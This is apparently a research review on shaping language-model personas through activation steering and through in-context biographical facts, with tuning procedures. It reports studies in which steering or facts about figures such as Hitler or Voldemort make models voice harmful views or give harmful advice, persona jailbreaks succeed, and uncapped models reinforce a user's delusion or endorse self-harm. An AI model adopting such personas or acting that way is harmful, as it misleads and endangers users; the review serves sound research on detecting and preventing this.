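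In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered only the last token of the prompt, or that token and the next four. Across four models and five tasks, including safety, sentiment and politeness, this often kept much of the effect of steering throughout the response and did less damage to general ability. In one example, they steered only the final token of a request for drug synthesis instructions, and the model began with "Sorry" and went on to refuse. Brief steering can also affect text well after the opening words, since it changed how models formatted a final answer after a stretch of reasoning.

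One explanation is that the model's early words become part of its context, and a model that has begun to refuse tends to carry on refusing. Another is that later tokens keep drawing on the altered activation through attention. Zhu and Zhu did not separate the two. They did work out how much stronger a push on one token must be to match a weaker push on many, at least for a single attention step:

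$$\beta = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i \in S} a_i}{a_j}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength used on every token in the set $S$, $a_i$ is the attention that token $i$ receives, and $\beta$ is the strength needed on token $j$ alone. If $S$ contains ten tokens that receive equal attention, steering only one of them takes ten times the strength to match the effect of steering all ten. The match is only approximate, because the vector can change how much attention a token receives.

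The two studies' results can be reconciled by the difference in their setups. Herbster and colleagues used a system prompt that opposed the steering, and the model could attend to that prompt at every step. Zhu and Zhu mostly used no opposing prompt, and they did not test long conversations or traits such as generosity. Adding the direction briefly is worth trying first when nothing in the prompt opposes the trait.

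### How strongly

Strengths from different papers are rarely comparable, because vectors differ in length, as do activations at different layers. Herbster and colleagues scale their vectors so that a strength of 1 equals the difference between the average responses with and without the trait. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which steers prose between calm and storm, gives strength as a share of the average activation length at the steered layer, from 0.05 to 0.5. If that average is 50 and the vector has a length of 5, a share of 0.2 means multiplying the vector by 2.

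Too little strength does nothing visible, and too much ruins the text. Taimeskhanov and colleagues explain why with a simplified model that has a single layer and has learned its training data perfectly. In that model, steering changes the probability of the next token $z$ according to

$$p_\alpha(z) \propto p_0(z)\, e^{\alpha M(z)}$$

where $p_0(z)$ is the unsteered probability and $M(z)$ is the token's average log-probability in contexts that show the trait minus its average in contexts that don't. Suppose the next word could be "good", "kind" or "selfless", with $M$ equal to 0, 1 and 2. These invented figures show what happens as the strength grows:

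| Strength | "good" | "kind" | "selfless" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 74% | 20% | 6% |
| 3 | 13% | 27% | 60% |
| 6 | under 0.1% | 2% | 98% |

"Kind" suits a generous character, but its probability rises and then collapses as stronger steering favours "selfless". At moderate strengths, the model has several suitable words to choose from, but at a strength of 6 it writes "selfless" almost regardless of whether the word fits the sentence. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens follow this pattern, and they also found it in real models.

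In real models, a very long added vector also drowns out the rest of the activation, because each layer rescales the activation before using it. Adding (3, 4) to the invented tokens (2, 1) and (5, 4) at a strength of 100 gives (302, 401) and (305, 404). Rescaled to length 1, these are (0.602, 0.799) and (0.603, 0.798). The two tokens had different meanings, but their activations are now almost identical. At the limit, the model's output no longer depends on the prompt. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered towards joy at a strength of 200, the most likely next words included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", whatever the question.

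They also show that, for small strengths, a model's error in predicting ordinary text grows with the square of the strength. Doubling a small strength therefore adds about four times as much error, and a very small strength adds almost none. Some of the added error is the intended effect, since a model that has become cheerful will be worse at predicting neutral web pages.

The usable range of steering strengths can be narrow. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), all 313 of a Qwen model's responses passed a coherence test at a strength of 1, but only 20% passed at 3 and about 1% at 5. The experiment steered the first 16 layers at once, which probably made the decline steeper than steering a single layer would have.

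### Fifty behaviours compared

Most studies of strength look at a handful of traits. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared 50 behaviours in five groups:

- personality traits, based on the Big Five
- misaligned behaviours, such as deception, manipulation and sycophancy
- stock characters, such as pirates and vegan advocates
- public figures, such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing
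- habits of style, such as double spacing and writing in capitals

The trait vectors were built as in the persona vectors pipeline and added at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, at strengths from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100 for expression of the trait, coherence and relevance to the question.

For most behaviours, the trait score rose at low strengths, peaked and then fell. For some habits of style, it kept rising at higher strengths. Coherence and relevance dropped from the start and approached zero at high strengths. The fall in trait score is compatible with the simplified model, in which the trait's words as a group only become more likely, because a judge reads whole answers. An answer that repeats one word or trails off into punctuation conveys little of the trait.

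Trait scores under steering varied widely between groups, averaging 90.8 for personality traits, 71.3 for misaligned behaviours, 67.1 for stock characters and 51.4 for public figures. The same model scored 89.1 for public figures when told whom to play, so it was capable of the role. Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a disposition but cannot supply facts. For example, a Marie Curie vector may change the tone of an answer without adding details from her biography.

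That conclusion is plausible, but the paper's results are mixed. In their analysis of strength, Bas and Novak report that stock characters and habits of style peaked highest, while personality traits and misaligned behaviours peaked lower and faded sooner. They do not reconcile this with the averages. They also steered only one layer of one small model, and they acknowledge that the judge may reward caricature over a subtle, realistic portrayal.

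The researchers expected a vector to work better if the two sets of examples used to build it were further apart. Across the 50 behaviours, the correlation between this separation and the trait score was −0.045, which is effectively zero. A sample of 50 could miss a modest relationship, but the result rules out separation as a reliable way to pick good vectors in advance. More data seemed to help. For the vegan character, vectors built from few examples worked best at low strengths, while vectors built from more examples still worked at higher strengths. The separation shrank as the data grew, so the improvement probably came from less noise.

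Coherence averaged 49.3 under steering, compared with about 88 for prompting. The steering average covers all trials, so it probably includes steering strengths that nobody would choose in practice, but it still shows that the results of steering depend heavily on tuning.

### Steering only when needed

Fixed addition shifts a token even if it already shows the trait. In the invented example, a token at (5, 4) has a projection of 6.2, near the cooperative mean. Adding (3, 4) moves it to (8, 8), with a projection of 11.2, far beyond any cooperative response. Shifting tokens like this is a likely source of the damage, and checking each token's projection before intervening would avoid it.

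Let $\hat v$ be the unit direction, $\rho$ the token's projection along it, and $m$ a threshold between the two groups. Herbster and colleagues propose two methods that change a token only if $\rho < m$. One moves its projection to a target value $s$:

$$h' = h + (s - \rho)\,\hat v$$

The other mirrors the projection across the threshold:

$$h' = h + 2\alpha(m - \rho)\,\hat v$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the token lands as far above the threshold as it started below it, and larger values send it further. A third option, which Lu and colleagues call activation capping, keeps the projection within a normal range. When the concern is a projection that drops too low, the cap acts as a floor $\tau$:

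$$h' = h + \max(\tau - \rho,\, 0)\,\hat v$$

In the invented example, the threshold is 3.9, midway between the class means' projections of 1.4 and 6.4. Using 6.4 as the target and 3.9 as the floor gives:

| Intervention | Token at (2, 1), projection 2.0 | Token at (5, 4), projection 6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed addition | (5, 5), projection 7.0 | (8, 8), projection 11.2 |
| Move to target | (4.64, 4.52), projection 6.4 | unchanged |
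| Mirror | (4.28, 4.04), projection 5.8 | unchanged |
| Floor | (3.14, 2.52), projection 3.9 | unchanged |

The methods differ most for a borderline token. If a token's projection is 3.8, mirroring moves it to 4.0 and the floor moves it to 3.9, but the target method moves it to 6.4. This makes the target method risky when ordinary text lies near the threshold.

Herbster and colleagues had this problem. They took their threshold from a logistic regression classifier, and in the Llama model many neutral tokens fell near or below the threshold for honesty. The target method then lowered the model's MMLU score by about 16 points. For compassion, where the groups were further apart, it lowered the score by 4 points. Fixed addition lowered the score by about 7 points for compassion, and mirroring barely lowered it.

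All three methods restored most of the model's compassion, with scores of 71 for mirroring, 75 for the target method and 78 for fixed addition. The methods differed more in longer conversations. After ten turns with a simulated user in distress, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply had risen from about 4% to 18% under fixed addition but stayed stable under mirroring. Herbster and colleagues also used the target and mirror methods to make models more honest in several settings outside their own tests. Checking the projections added no measurable time.

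Both methods needed settings well beyond the obvious ones. Mirroring worked best with $\alpha$ at 3 or 4, and the best targets lay 24 to 36 standard deviations above the average of the responses with the trait. The standard deviation comes from activations averaged over whole responses, which probably vary much less than those of single tokens, so these targets may be less extreme than they sound.

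### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues developed capping to stop models drifting out of their ordinary assistant character. To find the direction for this, they gave three models 275 roles, asking 240 questions under five system prompts for each role, which produced 1,200 responses per role from each model. A judge model marked whether the target model had played the role fully, played it partially while still calling itself an AI, or not played it. For each role, the researchers put full and partial performances in separate sets, discarded any set with fewer than ten responses, and averaged the activations in each remaining set. This gave between 377 and 463 role vectors per model.

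The first principal component of these vectors runs from roles like bard and ghost to roles like reviewer and consultant. The roles fell in nearly the same order along it in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The assistant's ordinary voice was only 3% of the range from the consultant end, but it was much nearer the middle on the next nine components.

This suggested a simpler definition of the Assistant Axis as another difference of means, the average activation when the model answers as itself minus the average of the vectors for fully played roles. The axis points in much the same direction as the leading component, but Lu and colleagues recommend it because the leading component's meaning can change between models. In Llama 3.1 70B, for example, the leading component did not clearly separate assistant-like roles from the rest.

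When Qwen 3 32B was asked to act as an economist and say where it came from, it normally replied that it was a language model developed by Alibaba. When steered away from the assistant end, it replied that it was born in São Paulo. Steering towards the assistant end made the models more resistant to persona-based jailbreaks, which are prompts that give a model a character who would agree to a harmful request. Without steering, these jailbreaks succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time.

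Models can also drift without anyone trying to trick them. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, requests for help with code kept the models near the assistant end, while conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the nature of AI, moved them away from it. A model's position depended mainly on the latest user message. The further a model was from the assistant end, the more often it answered a harmful question on the next turn, though the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). Distance alone isn't harmful, since "demon" gave more harmful answers than "angel" even though both were about equally far from the assistant.

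Capping acts only when the model's projection falls below the floor, and raises it back to the floor. Lu and colleagues tried floors at four percentiles of the projections in their role-play data, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. They report that this is also roughly the assistant's average projection. If so, the cap must also alter many ordinary replies. They had to cap several neighbouring layers at once to see a useful effect. The best ranges were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, which are later than the best layers for restoring compassion.

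With these settings, harmful responses to the jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some scores rose slightly. Lu and colleagues chose the settings using the same tests, so the figures may slightly overstate how well the method works. The jailbreaks originally worked at least 65% of the time, so more than a quarter would still succeed.

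They also replayed several troubling conversations with the cap. In one, a user who believed they were awakening the model said their family was worried. The uncapped Qwen model called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind", while the capped model hedged and did not reinforce the delusion. In another, the uncapped Llama model endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped model identified signs of serious distress.

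Lu and colleagues simulated most of the users with other language models and tested no frontier, reasoning or mixture-of-experts models. Capping at a normal value is a way to preserve a model's existing character, so someone who wants a model to be more generous than usual would have to set the floor higher or use one of the other methods.

### Choosing a layer and a strength

No formula yet predicts the best settings, so experimenters have to search for them. A reasonable procedure, drawing on the studies above, is as follows:

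1. **Divide the prompts.** Use one set to build the vector, another to tune it and a third for the final test. Otherwise the reported result will partly reflect luck in the search.
2. **Set a floor on coherence.** Score the unsteered model on the tuning prompts for the trait and for coherence. Herbster and colleagues accept only settings that keep at least 90% of the baseline's coherence, so a baseline of 94 gives a floor of about 85.
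3. **Try a few layers, mostly in the middle.** A full search soon becomes expensive. The *Typhoon* study tested 28 layers at eight strengths each, or 224 combinations. Differences between layers tend to be large, so a small set of prompts is enough to discard the bad ones.
4. **Find the highest acceptable strength at each layer.** *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), which also learns a separate strength for each token from the effects of prompts, uses a binary search. It starts with the range from 0 to 10 and tries 5. If the text is less coherent than the target, it tries 2.5, and if not, 7.5, halving the range each time. This works as long as coherence falls steadily with strength, as Bas and Novak found.
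5. **Pick the strength with the highest trait score within that range.** This may be well below the maximum, because the trait score often peaks before the text breaks down. If two settings score about the same, the weaker one is safer.
6. **Test general ability as well.** Fluent text can hide a loss of knowledge. The fixed addition that restored the Llama model's compassion met the coherence floor but still cost about 7 points on MMLU. Zhu and Zhu guard against this by rejecting any strength that keeps less than 80% of the unsteered model's score on a capability test.
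7. **Run the chosen setting once on the final test prompts and read some of the answers.** One of Bhandari and colleagues' examples shows why. Asked how it would approach an essay, their model steered towards low conscientiousness began by proposing to "wing it", which fits the trait. It ended with "My brain hurts! I wanna sleep!"

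## Conveying a trait through the prompt without naming it

Activation steering requires access to a model's internals, which companies rarely give for their commercial models. Anyone who can prompt a model can instead steer it with text, which can range from a plain label for the trait to details unrelated to it. The table gives invented examples for a cooperative persona, starting with the most explicit.

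| Means | Example | What the model has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Trait adjective | "You are a cooperative person." | Nothing, because the trait is in the prompt |
| Role description | "You have run the village tool library for twenty years." | What sort of person does that job |
| Backstory | "When the baker across the street lost her oven, my aunt let her use ours before dawn, and I carried the trays." | What the narrator took from the episode |
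| Past behaviour | An earlier answer about a colleague who had fallen behind: "I took half of her reports and we both finished on Friday." | That it should go on as it began |
| Biographical facts | "I live on Bagshot Row." "I work as a gardener." "My wife's name is Rose." | Who is speaking, and what he is like |

The biographical facts do not describe any cooperative behaviour. They work only if the model recognises Samwise Gamgee, the loyal gardener in *The Lord of the Rings*, and then behaves as he would. Prompts further down the table depend more on what the model already knows, and they may bring in unwanted traits. Sam is helpful, but he also has a rustic way of speaking and distrusts strangers.

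Even text with no apparent meaning can convey a persona. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* describes an experiment in which the context contained nonsensical, harmless questions answered only with "Yes" or "No". Models inferred something about the persona behind the answers and acted on it in later questions about safety, which were unrelated in meaning to the earlier ones. The paper attributes this to a drive for self-consistency. Filler text that looks neutral may therefore still affect a model's behaviour in an experiment.

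### Facts about a single figure

*In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests how far biographical facts can change a model without training. Earlier researchers had fine-tuned models on harmless facts about a historical figure and found that the models then answered unrelated questions as that figure might. Berczi and colleagues instead put facts about Adolf Hitler in the context. Each was a question with a first-person answer, such as "I was born in Austria near the German border" in reply to a question about birthplace. Other facts concerned his favourite music and daily habits. None was a political or ethical statement, and none identified him on its own.

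They varied the number of facts and then asked the model either who it was or something unrelated that would reveal its values. They asked each question 20 times in separate conversations, which gave 100 answers for each number of facts. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the answers about identity matched Hitler. It scored the other answers for alignment from 0 to 100, with low scores for harmful or hostile views.

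In Llama 3.3 70B, the share of answers given as Hitler rose along an S-shaped curve as the number of facts in the prompt grew. The first few facts had little effect, about six brought the share to one half, and with fifteen nearly every answer was in character. Berczi and colleagues explain the shape as Bayesian updating, with each fact adding evidence for one character. GPT-4.1 showed a similar curve that levelled off at about 90%. Qwen3 Next 80B needed more facts than Llama, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b needed the most.

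Alignment scores fell as the models adopted the persona. The size of the drop is less certain, because Berczi and colleagues report different figures for Llama. In their summary, its score falls from about 92 to 53, but in their main results it is only 20 to 30 with 32 facts. GPT-4.1's score fell only to between 70 and 80. On a broader set of 38 questions, Llama's score fell less, from about 91 to 74, partly because many of the added questions, particularly those on AI and society, had little to do with Hitler's views.

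In the later paper by Kim and colleagues, the change in a model's values depended on which figure it recognised from the facts. Given facts about harmless figures, models fully adopted the persona but gave almost no harmful answers. When the facts described harmful figures, models expressed those figures' characteristic views in up to 80% of answers to unrelated questions. These results are evidence against the possibility that a long and peculiar context makes any model behave worse, whoever the facts describe.

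### When facts produce no persona

Berczi and colleagues also tried three sets of facts about no particular person: names of German cities, Israeli dishes and birds. Fine-tuning on these sets had changed models' behaviour in earlier work, but putting even 90 examples in the prompt produced essentially no shift. Facts about American presidents had an intermediate effect. Once the prompt held 32 facts, 40 to 60% of answers related to a president. Berczi and colleagues conclude that the facts have to point to a coherent character who appears often in the model's training text.

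How easily a model takes on a persona also depends on the combination of model and character. GPT-4.1 took on the Hitler persona less easily than Llama, but it took on the Terminator persona after far fewer examples. In the films, the Terminator is a killer in 1984 and a protector in 1995. With the year set to 1984, about 44% of GPT-4.1's answers were in the killer's character after a single example, while Llama reached only about 30% after 32 examples. With the year set to 1995, both models gave such answers only about 2 to 8% of the time.

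A persona's fame seems to matter a great deal. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) applied the same method to Llama 3.3 70B with fifteen historical personas. Ten were real people, such as Charles Darwin and Thucydides, and five were anonymous types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. A judge model scored how often the answers embodied the persona and, on a scale from 0 to 100, how closely the model's general outlook resembled the persona's.

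| Context | Answers given as the persona | Outlook score |
|---|---|---|
| No facts | 0% | 5.3 |
| 6 facts | 10.4% | 4.9 |
| 10 facts | 25.1% | 13.1 |
| 20 facts | 46.9% | 28.4 |
| 32 facts | 50.4% | 30.4 |
| System prompt describing the persona | 100% | 59.0 |

The method looks slow and weak in these averages because they combine personas for which it works with personas for which it fails. With enough facts, the model answered as the more famous figures 80 to 100% of the time and never as the more obscure ones, which is the main reason the average levels off near one half. An experimenter who uses an obscure figure to convey generosity may see no effect from 32 facts, or even 64.

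Ordinary people are an extreme case of obscurity. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) put interview-style facts about real participants, such as their age, before records of psychology experiments. This had only a minor effect on how well models predicted each person's responses. The paper acknowledges that such prompts can make a model's answers look more like those of a population, which is easier than matching an individual. The task also differs from persona induction because the model had to predict what a particular stranger did, and a few biographical details may not help much with that.

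### Format and counter-evidence

A persona can become tied to the format of the examples that convey it. Berczi and colleagues mixed equal numbers of Hitler facts and ordinary AI answers, and put tags around the Hitler facts only. When the next question had the same tags, Llama answered as Hitler nearly every time. Without them, it stayed closer to its usual character. Moving the tags to the ordinary answers reversed the pattern. Cooperativeness conveyed through neatly formatted examples may also depend on their format, so it is worth testing with questions in a different format.

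Context can also weaken a persona learned in training. Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts, then filled its context with answers in which an AI explained, for example, that it has no body and so doesn't wear glasses. After two passes through the training data, when 71% of the model's identity answers were in character, these counterexamples recovered 68% of the lost alignment. After five passes, when 99% were in character, they recovered only 14%. Early in training, the first four to eight counterexamples strengthened the persona. Berczi and colleagues suspect that the model first recognised the question-and-answer format from its training and only later responded to what the answers said.

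### Is the trait adopted or acted?

A reader tried to reproduce the Hitler experiment with Llama 3.3 70B and got a different kind of answer. With 15 questions and answers in the prompt, the model replied that the user seemed to be trying to "piece together a profile or biography of a person". In another run, it described the views such a person would probably hold, then gave a neutral answer of its own. The reader suspected that the model had inferred what the experimenter wanted and was following an implied instruction to play a part.

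Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen the same thing and that persona induction through context is "largely role-play", but argued that a model playing a character still often takes on the character's behaviour. The reader's version also put everything in one user message, so the earlier answers did not appear to be the model's own. This may have made it easier for the model to comment on the character from outside.

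*Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, June 2026) measures the depth of a persona with 30 test items. GPT-4.1 took on the persona of Lord Voldemort, the villain of the *Harry Potter* books, through several methods, and introduced itself as Voldemort under each. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version made with in-context facts gave a standard refusal, while the version made with a two-sentence system prompt advised turning the public against the journalists. The in-context versions also tended to drop the persona when asked to step out of character and say what they really were.

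Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly took on the personas from context. Even with a system prompt, it scored 0.35 for depth of adoption as Voldemort, compared with 0.96 for Llama. *Personascope* suggests that Anthropic's character training may be responsible. A developer can't assume that a set of facts that works on one company's model will work on another's.

Asking a model whether it is acting is an unreliable way to find out. When personas were tied to a format, the model acknowledged playing a part 95% of the time in response to leading questions and 45% of the time in response to open ones.

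*Personascope* used Marie Curie as its harmless control. Models could take on her identity deeply while their score for changed values stayed near zero. But five of the six components of that score measure refusals and alignment, so it mainly detects changes for the worse. The score would not have shown it if the Curie persona had made a model more honest or generous. Similarly, harmless figures in Kim and colleagues' work produced almost no harmful answers, which shows that the facts did little damage but not that they conveyed a good trait.

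### Reading belief from activations

Sturgeon and colleagues looked for signs of belief inside the model with a truth probe, a classifier that uses the model's activations on a statement to score how true the model represents it as being. They trained the probe on 800 true and 800 false statements, then used it to compare false claims the persona would have accepted, such as Darwin's belief that light waves travel through an invisible ether, with claims on similar topics that the persona would have known to be false.

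Every kind of statement scored lower under a persona, and the false claims the persona accepted fell the least. With 32 facts in the context, they fell by 0.46 less than the other falsehoods on the probe's scale, and with a system prompt by 0.86 less. They still scored close to the other falsehoods, whereas the ether claim should have moved towards the scores of true statements if the model had come to believe what Darwin believed. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that prompts and in-context facts change what a model says much more than what it represents as true.

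Two controls tested whether even this small effect came from the persona. One replaced the facts about a figure with encyclopedia-style facts of similar length. The other used 32 facts drawn at random from the other fourteen personas. The table gives the difference between the two kinds of falsehood in each case, and larger numbers mean that the persona's own beliefs were spared more.

| Facts in the context | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3-8B |
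|---|---|---|
| About the persona | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| Shuffled from other personas | 0.67 | −0.27 |
| Copied from Wikipedia | 0.36 | −0.16 |
| Wikipedia-style, written by a GPT model | 0.33 | −2.24 |

In Qwen, only the matching facts had a positive effect. In Llama, three quarters of the effect remained when the facts were about a mix of other people, so most of it can't have come from recognising the figure. Facts about various historical people may be enough to suggest that the speaker lives in the past.

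The Llama column is also weaker evidence, because its numbers appear to come from layer 30. In the paper's own check, the probe at that layer could no longer separate true from false once the text was in chat format. The 0.46 result comes from layer 56, where the probe still worked.

A behavioural test supported the same conclusion. Sturgeon and colleagues made the model assert one of the persona's false beliefs and then told it that many experts disagreed. After fine-tuning on 300 answers in the persona's voice, Llama defended these beliefs 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true statements. It defended the false beliefs even less often when given the persona through a system prompt or in-context facts. It often retracted a claim while still speaking in character, so a loss of the persona does not fully explain the retractions. Open Character Training, a more intensive method that trains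 a character into the weights, raised the rate of defending false beliefs to 62%.

Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, questions how much truth probes reveal about a model's answers. He prompted models from four families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models affirmed 41 to 89% of falsehoods people believed at the time, compared with 3 to 6% without the persona. Unlike Sturgeon and colleagues, he found that the probe moved towards "true" on these claims.

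Ghosh then removed the truth directions from the models' activations. If the models' answers depended on those directions, this should have removed most of the persona's effect, but the effect shrank by only 0 to 13%. He also tried a probe placed where the model produces its answer. Its readings correlated strongly with the answers (0.82 to 0.94) but accounted for only 1 to 18% of the effect. Ghosh is less sure of the mechanism than of the effect itself. He tested only linear probes, so the models may represent truth in some other form that does affect the answer.

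If a truth probe's output stays the same when a model takes on a persona, that doesn't prove the model is acting, nor does a change in output prove that its beliefs have changed. Behaviour is more persuasive evidence that models are acting, because they drop in-context personas when asked and rarely defend the persona's false beliefs.

Traits may behave differently from beliefs, however. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* reports that documents in the context could change the model's propensities but did not make it hold false beliefs. Changing propensities would be enough for many purposes. A model that is only playing a generous person when it divides a sum of money still gives the money away. Whether the model has adopted the trait or is only acting it matters more when someone challenges the persona, or when a conversation goes on long enough for the persona to fade.

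### How long a persona lasts

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) followed personas through conversations of more than 100 rounds. Seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and open models from three families, were given system prompts describing eight fictional characters, among them Michael Scott of *The Office* and HAL 9000. In one type of conversation, users asked about the character, such as its favourite book. In the other, they made ordinary requests, such as for recipes and travel plans. The researchers cut each conversation at ten points and tested the model at each one to see how its behaviour changed with length.

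All measures of the persona declined, including its style of speech, its knowledge of its own background and its consistency in character. The models' scores on a Big Five questionnaire moved from the character's towards those of the same model with no persona. By the final round, the number of word patterns that distinguished persona answers from ordinary ones had fallen by 41%. Even the longest conversation filled less than three quarters of the available context, so the models had not run out of context. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing conversation dilutes the description of the persona, so the model returns to its default character.

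Personas faded faster when users asked for help with tasks. This is a problem for giving a trait to a working agent, since most of an agent's context consists of tasks. Larger models kept their personas better, but still lost some of them. Models also followed general instructions less well in character than without a persona.

More than 99.99% of the conversations in WildChat, a large collection of real exchanges with chatbots, have fewer rounds than this. The study used explicit descriptions in the system prompt and well-known characters with strong mannerisms, so it doesn't show whether a trait conveyed by biographical facts would last as long, or whether a quiet disposition such as generosity would fade at the same rate as Michael Scott's jokes.

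### Training a model to ignore biography

Developers can train a model not to pick up personas from its context. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) used consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way whether or not distracting text is present. They worked with a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, though the version differs between the paper's main text and appendix. Before training, with 32 facts in the context, the model took on the identity of harmful figures in 93% of tests and of harmless ones in 97%.

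The most successful variant trained the model on its own answers. Gautam and colleagues recorded its answers to questions with no biography in the prompt, then added facts about Hitler to the prompts and trained it to give the same answers. Training used only 200 such examples, mixed with 200 ordinary instructions, and took about 12 minutes on one GPU. Afterwards, the model took on none of the 44 personas they tested, 43 of which were not used in training.

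Training with facts about Gandhi had the same result. The model had apparently learned to ignore biographical cues, whatever the character was like. The drawback is that harmless personas disappear along with harmful ones, so a developer could no longer use facts about a generous person to make the model more generous.

The other variants had different drawbacks. One matched the model's internal values at the step in each layer that processes each token separately. It also eliminated the personas, but the alignment score with harmless figures in the context fell from 90 to 60. The score was exactly 60 for all 20 figures, which suggests that the model gave much the same answer each time. Another variant, which matched the model's attention patterns, cut adoption of both harmful and harmless personas roughly in half and kept the alignment score for harmless figures at 98.

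The best variant's complete success may be partly due to the choice of test questions. Gautam and colleagues measured identity and alignment with four questions, all of which were also in the pool they drew the training questions from, so only the personas were new to the model.

### A procedure for conveying a trait through facts

A persona prompt needs retesting whenever the model or the wording changes. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed one attribute at a time, such as tolerance for risk, in a short persona statement and measured how far this moved a model's preference between two answers. They tested 57 attributes on seven pairs of small open models, each pair made up of a base model and a trained version of it. For each pair, they estimated how much training had strengthened or weakened each attribute's effect.

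In two of the pairs, these estimates gave clearly better predictions for new questions than the assumption that training had scaled every attribute's effect equally. But when Zhou and colleagues applied one pair's estimates to another, the estimates did worse than that assumption in 40 of 42 cases, even after an adjustment for overall strength. Rewording the prompts also made old estimates less useful in all six pairs tested, though changing only the examples often did less harm. These tests used explicit statements about a person. Estimates for biographical facts may well transfer less reliably, because the effects of such facts depend more on what a particular model knows.

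The studies above suggest the following procedure, with cooperation as the example:

1. Pick a well-known character, or a well-known type of character, whose cooperativeness is part of their reputation. In a separate conversation, ask the model to describe the character. If it doesn't mention cooperation or something close to it, choose another.
2. Write at least 32 facts as first-person answers to ordinary questions. Leave out the character's name, the trait and any deed that displays it. Show each fact on its own to a second model and discard any from which it can guess the trait.
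3. Vary the number of facts. Sturgeon and colleagues used 0, 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 15, 20 and 32, which is fine enough to show where a curve turns upwards. At each number, ask who the model is and give it unrelated tasks that require a choice about cooperating, each in a fresh conversation. With 100 answers, a share near one half is still uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.
4. Repeat the test with neutral facts of the same length, and with facts shuffled from many other characters. Suppose the model cooperates 50% of the time with no facts, 54% with neutral ones, 61% with shuffled ones and 70% with the matching ones. The total gain is 20 points, but only 9 of them depend on the facts belonging to this character. Facts about an equally famous but selfish character make a useful further comparison, because they show whether the model is responding to the trait or merely to a famous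 name.
5. Reword the questions, remove any distinctive formatting and run the test again. Use open questions, since leading ones can make a persona look deeper than it is.
6. Test the trait again after as many rounds of ordinary work as the model will face in use.

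## Choosing between prompts and activation steering

A few examples in a prompt and a small steering vector can move a model towards the same persona. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) explains both effects with one equation, which treats a model as assigning a probability to a persona. Each example in the prompt adds evidence for the persona, while a steering vector changes the persona's prior probability, which is its probability before the model reads any examples.

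### Adding up the evidence

The two effects don't add up as percentages, because new evidence shifts a probability near 50% much more than one near 2% or 98%. They do add up as log-odds. If the persona has probability $p$, its odds are $p/(1-p)$, and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of that:

$$L = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, +2 to 88%, −2 to 12% and −4 to about 2%. The equation that Bigelow and colleagues fit to a model's answers is

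$$L = b + a m + \gamma N^{k}$$

Here $b$ is the log-odds with no examples and no steering, $m$ is the steering strength, $a$ is how much each unit of strength adds, and $N$ is the number of examples. The numbers $\gamma$ and $k$ set how quickly the examples add up. (The paper writes the exponent $k$ as $1-\alpha$.)

The last term raises $N$ to a power below 1 because earlier research found that extra context improves a model's predictions by less and less, following a power law. If every example added the same amount, the term would be $\gamma N$. The steering term comes from the linear representation hypothesis. If the log-odds of a persona depend linearly on how far an activation lies along one direction, moving the activation a fixed distance along it adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, whatever the prompt contains.

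Suppose a persona starts at log-odds of −4 and $N$ examples add $\sqrt{N}$. A steering vector is worth +2. These invented numbers give:

| Examples | Log-odds, no vector | Probability, no vector | Log-odds with vector | Probability with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% | −2 | 12% |
| 1 | −3 | 5% | −1 | 27% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% | 0 | 50% |
| 9 | −1 | 27% | 1 | 73% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% | 2 | 88% |
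| 36 | 2 | 88% | 4 | 98% |

Without the vector, the persona reaches 50% at 16 examples, because $\sqrt{16} = 4$ cancels the −4. The vector adds 2, so the examples only have to supply the other 2, which takes four examples. A vector worth −2 would raise the halfway point to 36 examples.

The table also shows why behaviour can change suddenly. Without the vector, going from one example to four raises the probability by 7 points, but going from nine to 36, also a fourfold increase, raises it by 61. Similarly, the vector adds 10 points when there are no examples and 46 when there are nine. An experimenter who tried this vector on short prompts might conclude that it was weak, then find that the model adopts the persona in a longer conversation. The change looks even sharper if the model always gives its more probable answer, because that answer flips when the log-odds pass 0. The S-shaped curves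 in the experiments with biographical facts fit the same pattern.

### Testing the equation

Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation on five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. They chose these partly because chat models rarely express them unprompted, which makes it possible to see the whole curve. For each persona, they gave the model 1,000 statements and asked whether it would say each one. The answer that fitted the persona was "yes" for half the statements and "no" for the other half, so a model couldn't score well just by agreeing.

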